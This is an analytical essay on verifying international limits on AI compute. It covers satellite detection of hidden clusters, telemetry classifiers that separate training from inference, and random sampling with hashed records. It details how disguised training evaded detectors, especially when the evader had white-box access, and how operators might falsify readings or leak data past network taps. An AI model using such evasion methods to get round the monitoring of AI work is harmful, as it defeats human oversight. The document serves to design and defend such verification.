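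The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill does not prescribe a technology and lets offline sites use periodic inspections instead. It also says Nvidia accepts that software could verify location. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* counted nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it stands to gain from the law. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for its chips. Smugglers presumably would not install it, so it mainly helps honest owners show that they are complying.

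### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Published estimates of the largest cluster a state could hide differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because they answer different questions.

| Starting point | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of sites whose owners are not hiding them | Searchers would find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more |
| The same search when owners are hiding them | Searchers could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 |
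| Chips with no known owner | At most about a million chips, in one place or many |
| Electricity from a reactor like those on aircraft carriers | Enough power for 100,000 H100s or more |

Koopmanschap and Barten give the first three figures, and the last follows from the comparison in *Mechanisms to Verify*. The million is an upper limit on the total number of untraced chips. Running that many H100s at one site would take about a thousand megawatts, as much as New Carlisle, so anyone with a million hidden chips would probably have to spread them out. The reactor figure shows that a state could supply the power, but not that it could hide the reactor, the building or the staff.

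The estimate of 10,000 depends on a single public study of satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth. A builder who knew how the search worked might hide a site considerably better than the owners in that study, who were not trying to avoid detection.

The size of the largest hidden site would also matter less if developers could train a model across many small ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that a state could not verify AI rules by outside observation alone. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the minimum size of a dangerous cluster to fall as training methods improve. A search that can only find sites with at least 10,000 chips would then miss smaller sites that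 matter, even if their owners had done nothing to hide them.

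## Recognising AI training when the detector is known

A monitor can know where a data centre is without knowing what its chips are doing. The difference would matter under *An International Agreement*, for example, which would restrict large training runs but let developers keep running finished models. An AI company might then want to show a foreign government that it is serving customers and not training new models, a need that *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes. To check this, the monitor would need a workload classifier, a program that uses signals such as power draw to infer what kind of work a chip is doing.

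The watched party would probably know how the classifier works, since states that distrust each other would each want to inspect it before relying on its reports. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier and repeatedly tried to defeat it. In the last round, they used full knowledge of how it worked. Their experiment offers a rare measure of what a watched party gains from such knowledge.

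### How training differs from inference

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, each token goes through the model once, in what engineers call the forward pass. This takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For a model with *N* parameters, the operations per token are therefore about

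2*N* for inference, and 2*N* + 4*N* = 6*N* for training.

A model with 70 billion parameters performs 140 billion operations per token in inference and 420 billion in training. Energy use is roughly proportional to computation, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text.

The chip must then update the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this step the most recognisable part of training. Power draw dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory.

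The threefold difference is not enough to identify training, because a monitor does not know how many tokens a chip has processed. In an hour, a chip serving customers can process three times as many tokens as one training a model and use the same amount of energy. Rahman and Tajdari also tried to separate the two by how much computation a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, but 101 of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. A useful classifier therefore has to track how a chip's activity changes over time.

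### The experiment

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. They recorded these once a second. The readings contain no customer data or model parameters, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip.

The team made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the team had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the other 185 were work such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation.

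The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that each vote on the answer. It first checks whether a chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. For the second check, the team withheld absolute levels of power and memory use so that the classifier would rely on rhythms and patterns instead of the characteristics of a particular chip. It classified 30-second periods correctly 98.2 per cent of the time. When the team trained it on eight chip models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4 per cent of the time.

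Even so, the false alarms would be a burden. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training periods but also flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are secretly training. A single check would flag about 99 of them along with about 303 innocent chips, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. A monitor could wait for repeated alarms before sending an inspector, though an innocent program that sets off one false alarm may keep setting them off.

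The team then ran five rounds. In each round they designed new ways to disguise training, aimed at the detector's weaknesses, and then retrained the detector on the results. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. In the last round they made the evader white-box, meaning it had access to the detector's internals.

The table shows how much of the disguised training each version of the detector caught. The ranges run from the most successful disguise to the least. For the last column, the team retrained the detector with one family left out at a time, then tested it on that family.

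| Round | Original detector | Previous round's detector | Retrained, disguise seen before | Retrained, disguise not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | same as original | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, detector known | not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

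### What the evader gained from knowing the detector

By the fourth round, the best new single-chip disguise escaped the detector only 17 per cent of the time before retraining. When the evader could examine the detector's internals, the best disguise escaped 94 per cent of the time. This access helped the evader much as the KH-11 manual helped the Soviets.

The experiment measured the value of a leak less precisely than the gap between 17 and 94 per cent suggests. In the third round, disguises made without the internals had escaped the existing detector about half the time. The people making the disguises had also built the detector, so they were never really ignorant of how it worked. A cleaner test would give two equally skilled teams the same amount of time and show the internals to only one.

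Retraining fully restored detection of disguises in the detector's training data. For white-box disguises outside that data, the retrained detector identified 87 per cent of one family, averaged over eight variants, and 43 per cent of the other, averaged over three. With so few variants, both averages are rough, especially the second.

A new disguise can also evade a detector without any leak. One first-round disguise, made without access to the detector's internals, escaped the retrained detector 41 per cent of the time when the detector had not been trained on it. That detector, however, had only two other families of disguise to learn from. Gargiulo and Kulp similarly found that an unfamiliar disguise was harder for their detector to handle than an unfamiliar AI model.

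The 100 per cent figures also leave out the time a real monitor would need to discover a disguise. The team could retrain at once because they had made the disguises themselves. A monitor would have to catch an evader or think of the same method independently. The delay could be long, as it was with the hacking tools that Buckeye used for a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

The study also had no sixth round in which the evader examined the retrained detector. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an evader with access to the detector's internals can always win, and how much computing power it would lose by evading. They call the white-box round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. But if a treaty requires both sides to approve the classifier, a developer does not need to steal it, and the white-box results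 apply to the ordinary case.

### How far the results apply

The most encouraging result comes from tests on groups of chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and this traffic gives the detector more to recognise. On groups of up to eight chips, the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of the training disguised with four families of methods, even when the family was new to it. But these disguises date from the fourth round, before the evader had access to the detector's internals. The white-box tests apparently used single chips, so nobody yet knows how well a white-box evader could disguise training on a group.

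The tests also used only eight chips, while a large modern cluster has 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to remain distinctive because the chips must communicate so much. This is plausible, but bigger runs also use different network equipment between servers, which the team did not test. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the results may not apply to chips from Huawei or Google. A government with a large budget might also find better disguises than two researchers using standard AI software.

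The line between training and inference may be unclear. Developers now often improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of this computation is inference, even though its purpose is training. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

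Disguising training to evade a detector also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp found that four types of disguise cut training speed on a single chip by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a developer would need more than three times as many chips to finish on schedule, which would make the data centre easier to find. A government preparing for war might accept these drawbacks more readily than a company would.

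### Readings that the operator can falsify

The experiment assumes that the nine readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who rents its chips, because the customer does not control the underlying machine. A state that owns its data centre controls the machine and could send the monitor false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the hardware would have to protect the readings at their source, sign them, and check that the monitoring program was authentic. Current chips do not offer all of this.

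Some evidence suggests that outside measurements would help. The team plugged one desktop computer into a power meter and compared 13,571 pairs of readings. The meter's readings broadly matched the chip's own figures. They also showed that some disguised runs made the rest of the computer use 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The chip's readings did not include this extra power.

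Gargiulo and Kulp clamped an auditor's current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, so they did not need the chip's own readings. They sampled the sensor about ten million times a second. Their classifier was 97 per cent accurate at separating training, inference and other work, even on AI models it had not seen. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of four unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised that to at least 98 per cent. However, they did not test the rule against an evader who knew about it, and an auditor would need physical access to every monitored chip.

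Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but trained the detector only on permitted work, so it flags everything else. This makes evasion harder for someone who knows the design, because hidden training must closely resemble the declared work, whereas any workload that does not look like training can evade a conventional classifier. The detector caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

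However, Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and did not test an evader who adapted to the detector. The design also depends on a recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem. The monitor can test the detector on known training, but Kimpson found a kind of corruption that this test misses.

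*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a chip is busy without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. A monitor sends the chip a new puzzle over the network and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is doing other work. In one test, an older Nvidia chip took an average of 19 seconds to solve a puzzle when idle, 33 seconds while running a small language model, and 52 seconds while running a larger one. Solving times for this puzzle vary widely by chance, so a single late answer is weak evidence that the chip is busy. If the times follow an exponential distribution, as the experiment suggests, an idle chip would take longer than 52 seconds about 6 per cent of the time (e^(−52/19)).

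Another test checks the chip's memory. The monitor fills 60 gigabytes of it with random data and later, without warning, requests a calculation that uses all of the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, fetching it delays the answer by more than a third of a second. On a chip with 96 gigabytes, a model that needed 48 could not fit alongside the test data, and the delay revealed it. Knowing about the test in advance does not give the operator any more memory.

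These puzzles show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. They are most useful if the chip's owner has declared it idle. Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as a study of detecting training, but its experiments ran the puzzles alongside inference. Monfared and colleagues do not claim that the method withstands every adversary, and they set no thresholds from which anyone could calculate error rates.

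### Training split between cloud companies

A developer might also divide a training run between several cloud companies so that no single part is large enough to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They argue that regulators could detect it and propose an algorithm, but report no experiment.

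They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies know who their customers are, record how much computation and data traffic each job uses, and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They also assume that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more would be out of date. Their argument therefore does not cover a state that trains in its own data centres.

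A cloud company would flag any job that exceeds a limit on total computation, speed or traffic between machines. Seferis and Fist suggest a computation limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold above which an American executive order required developers to report training runs until January 2025. The regulator would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that exchange data across different cloud companies. The speed limit is meant to catch developers who want a result soon, since a run of 10²⁶ operations takes more than three years at speeds below about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

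This approach is less vulnerable to publication than a classifier that looks for patterns. As Seferis and Fist point out, someone disguising a job can add activity to it but cannot remove the computation that training requires. Slowing the job down would delay its finish, but the deadline leaves room for some disguise. Even the disguise with the most overhead that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would stretch a 100-day run to about 326 days, well within the 18-month deadline.

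The limits would also catch a lot of honest inference. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few customers to be big enough to need inspecting. Rahman and Tajdari think detection would instead depend on each cloud company reliably recognising training. They are probably right if many customers run inference on a large scale, since inspectors who relied on the limits would then spend most of their time on legitimate businesses.

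Seferis and Fist identify one kind of training that would defeat their method, in which separate parts exchange almost no data. Researchers have already cut this traffic about 500-fold for models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist doubt that the technique will work as well for the largest models, and note that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the possibility more seriously, warning that recent advances could let developers do the largest training runs on scattered hardware. Such methods would probably also weaken the proposal in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* to block large training runs, without having to classify the work, by capping the bandwidth between chips.

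## Keeping AI-compute monitoring effective after publication

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and the manual. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. The one-time codes on Soviet missile telemetry followed this rule, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. American analysts knew how such codes worked but could not read the fuel flow without the random numbers. The KH-11 satellite, by contrast, depended on hiding what it was, a secret the CIA could not replace once the Soviets had the satellite's manual.

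Anyone monitoring AI compute under a treaty should expect the watched party to know the method. The monitor therefore needs something that stays secret even when the method is known, like the key in an encryption system.

### What could serve as the key

Random sampling comes closest to a check that still works after its method is published. If a monitor checks a few hundred randomly chosen records out of millions, the data centre's operator may know exactly how the checks work but cannot know which records the monitor will pick. Nobody can steal the selection in advance because it has not been made yet, and knowing last month's selection does not help predict next month's.

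Both sides have to trust that the draw is random. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, suggest coin-flip protocols for generating random numbers. In a typical protocol, each side picks a number and sends the other a sealed version that it cannot later change. Both sides then open their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose at random. A side that foresees an unwelcome result could refuse to open its number, so the rules have to treat refusal as a failed check.

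A hardware signing key, which a chip uses to prove a report is genuine, is more exposed because it sits for years inside a building the operator controls. The record of such hardware is mixed at best, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Chip makers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

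Unpublished detector settings are the weakest of these secrets. An operator who can see which jobs trigger an inspection may be able to work out the settings by trial and error. Every site probably uses the same settings for months, so one leak affects them all, and the monitor may not notice it. Replacing the settings requires research to find new signs of training, whereas generating a new random number takes almost no effort. Rahman and Tajdari's last round of tests suggests how much such a leak can help an evader.

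### How likely detection has to be

A monitor can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if the monitor catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20 per cent, assuming that a state loses the gain when it is caught. But a trained model is easy to copy and hard to confiscate. If the state keeps the gain, the threshold rises to *G*/*L*, or 25 per cent. If other governments punish only half the violations they detect, the original threshold doubles to 40 per cent. A state that values a military lead at nine times the likely penalty would need to face a 90 per cent chance of detection to be deterred.

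Random checks can reach such levels cheaply. If a fraction *f* of the records show a violation and the monitor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of records show the violation, checking 300 records finds it about 95 per cent of the time, and checking 23 is enough to reach the 20 per cent threshold. The total number of records barely affects these figures if it is much larger than the sample. Publishing the formula does not help the cheater, because it does not reveal which records the monitor will draw.

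The cheater can still spread the violation more thinly. If only 0.1 per cent of records show it, 300 checks find it 26 per cent of the time, and the monitor needs about 3,000 to restore a 95 per cent chance of detection. Publication can also make each check less reliable, because choosing records at random doesn't help the monitor recognise a violation in the records it opens. If a known disguise fools half the checks, 300 samples find a 1 per cent violation 78 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore also needs a check that is hard to fool, such as repeating the calculation and comparing the answers.

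### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data travelling between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
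| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, compared with the declared work | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations through inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

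A complete monitoring layer must establish that the operator described its computing truthfully, that this computing obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. If a monitor detects 90 per cent of violations at known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a rational cheater will build a hidden one, so the effective detection rate is about 30 per cent.

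Several monitoring layers detect far more violations than one if they fail independently. If three layers each detect a violation half the time, the chance that it escapes all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so together they detect 87.5 per cent of violations. If publication cuts each layer's detection rate to 20 per cent, together they still detect 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, well above the 20 per cent threshold. These rates are invented, but they show how a system could still work after every layer is badly weakened. The extra layers add nothing, though, if one stolen key or software flaw defeats all three.

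In practice, monitoring layers may be less independent than their designers intend. Network taps and analogue sensors, for example, would both send data to trusted computers for analysis. If those computers had the same flaw, a cheater could defeat both layers at once. A monitor should therefore buy equipment from different suppliers and check each pair of layers for any single failure that would disable both.

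Layers of monitoring can also strengthen one another. An interviewee with chip-manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a design change to an existing chip. A state that sabotaged chips to defeat one layer would therefore create potential whistleblowers for another. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With only 20 people it would be 18 per cent, and lower still if the state chose the most loyal. AI systems that take over engineering work could make such small teams practical.

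Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a monitor gains from combining methods. They assumed that the operator tries to defeat the audit, so their results allow for some of the effects of publication. In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the declared capacity. One actual schedule, which matched the expected energy use, hid at least 41 per cent. When the monitor could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent in the most restricted case, which is still the work of about 5,900 chips at a site with 100,000.

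### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to a whole data centre. The paper, from the American AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips.

The monitoring scheme relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Network taps would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips and send the hashes to both the operator and the monitor. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it. The hashes commit the operator to one version of that data, even though the monitor has seen none of it.

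Later, the monitor picks hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. Each side owns one of the computers, and a third party owns at least one. Each computer re-runs the calculation and checks it against the rules. If the computers agree, only a short verdict leaves the sealed set. Data that is missing or does not match its hash counts as a failed check. If the re-run gives a different answer or the computers disagree, an investigation follows.

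Re-running an AI calculation exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an operator might exploit unverifiable rounding errors to hide extra work. Cankaya's solution is to record the chip model, the software versions, how many requests the chips handled at once, and a few other details that determine the rounding. The demonstration used a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

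Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. They show mathematically that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the data. Such proofs are slow to produce, but random sampling needs few of them. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, three A100s could produce more than 300 proofs a day.

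Stored records also let the monitor apply better methods to past activity, so a cheater has to fool both this year's software and any software the monitor may run on the same records years later. American analysts did something similar when they went back over ten years of satellite pictures and found the Soviet command posts at Chekhov and Sharapovo. But the operator has to keep the data that long, and a violation discovered after five years may already have achieved its purpose.

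The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers only the data centres that the monitor knows about. Finding undeclared ones is outside the paper's scope.

### Would a cheater fear being caught once?

Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such an adversary cheats when it expects to get away with it and complies when detection is likely. Because it is exposed the first time it fails to stay hidden, defending against it takes far fewer resources than defending against an openly hostile attacker, who can try again after every failure.

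Cankaya acknowledges that a cosmic ray or a software error can produce the same mismatch as cheating, and that a cheater can blame a malfunction. Suppose a monitor makes 300 checks a day and one honest record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons. At least one honest record will then fail on about 95 days a year. If the monitor investigates only when two records fail on the same day, false alarms drop to about 13 a year, but the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation on a given day falls from 95 to 80 per cent. An 80 per cent chance is still a strong deterrent if the investigation can reach a clear answer. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for these investigations, but has not specified one.

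A state may also violate an agreement knowing that it will be caught. The Soviet Union encrypted most of the SS-25's telemetry even though American receivers could detect the encryption, denied any violation, and continued. A government close to finishing a powerful model might decide that the lead was worth the sanctions. The covert-adversary assumption is most plausible when the parties value the agreement itself and each violation brings only a modest gain.

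Because the design is public, a cheating state could also build a copy of the monitoring system, test attacks on it in secret, and use only those that reliably work. If an attack exploits a permanent flaw, using it a hundred times may be little riskier than using it once, so the usual calculation, which treats each check as an independent chance of detection, would overstate the danger to the cheater. Cankaya replies that the attack would have to beat every layer at once, every time, using a flaw that public testing had missed. This is a good argument for using several layers and testing them thoroughly, but it does not show that the risk of a successful attack is small.

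### What to publish and what to keep secret

The main practical reason to publish a monitoring device's design is to let outsiders test it. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. One of them described a laboratory that does 90 per cent of its adversarial testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study. A hostile intelligence service will examine a monitoring device whether or not its design is public, so secrecy mostly hinders the people who would report its flaws.

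Publication also makes the monitoring more acceptable to the parties. An operator needs to know that a tap on its network does not steal models or customer data, and it can check this only by inspecting the design. Citizens and smaller states have a similar interest in confirming that a system meant for large training runs does not also monitor everyone else.

Secrecy slows adaptation. The Soviets apparently left equipment uncovered for more than a year because they misjudged the KH-11 satellite. Baker and colleagues accept that openness could help an operator deceive the monitor, especially if there is too little time to fix every weakness. They suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential, so that a cheater has to worry about both.

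But a secret method deters only a cheater who suspects it exists. Its evidence is also awkward to use because an accusation reveals what the accuser can see, as the United States found in the SS-25 dispute. START avoided much of this problem by having both sides exchange telemetry tapes. Secrecy seems most useful for details that expire quickly, such as the next random draw or the date of a surprise inspection, and for intelligence work that governments will do anyway. Monitoring under the agreement should still be able to detect serious violations if all its longer-lived secrets leak.

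### Noticing a decline

A monitor that stops finding violations cannot tell from that alone whether everyone is complying or someone has learned to evade it. The best direct test is to plant violations. A separate team could carry out forbidden training runs at known sites without telling the analysts, and record how many they catch. If the analysts usually catch 95 per cent, they would catch 16 or fewer out of 20 by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so even a small programme could reveal a substantial decline. The team would have to keep inventing new disguises, since detectors are best at catching familiar ones.

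Whenever the monitor improves its software, it can also re-examine a random sample of past records and count the violations that the earlier version missed. This count is a lower bound because it includes only violations that the new software can recognise. The monitor should track how long it takes to catch each new disguise after first learning of it.

Kimpson and colleagues' figure for the largest amount of computing that could stay hidden would also be useful here if the monitor recalculated it whenever chips or evasion methods changed. A rise from 6 to 20 per cent would be a warning even if no one had cheated yet. The monitor could publish the figure without revealing anything about a particular operator. The share of manufactured chips that inspectors cannot locate would serve the same purpose for hidden data centres.

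### What nobody has built or tested

Physical inspection is ready to use now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The highest level of assurance in one auditing framework adds destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, but the framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

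The technical layers are much less mature. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to evade them until researchers make substantial progress. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, in which tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips check how operators use those chips. After a workshop, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that reliable, large-scale versions need further research.

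Many parts of the low-trust design already exist separately. Stock exchanges and telephone companies, for example, use network taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate the complete gateway, which would hash the traffic and remove hidden signals from it. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data, and the taps must either enclose the whole cluster or sample very fast internal links.

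An operator might also send information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but not eliminate them. It is unclear how much hidden AI work an operator could direct through such a narrow channel. To find out, a skilled team would have to try to run undeclared work on a monitored cluster and get the results out. They cannot do this until someone builds a prototype.
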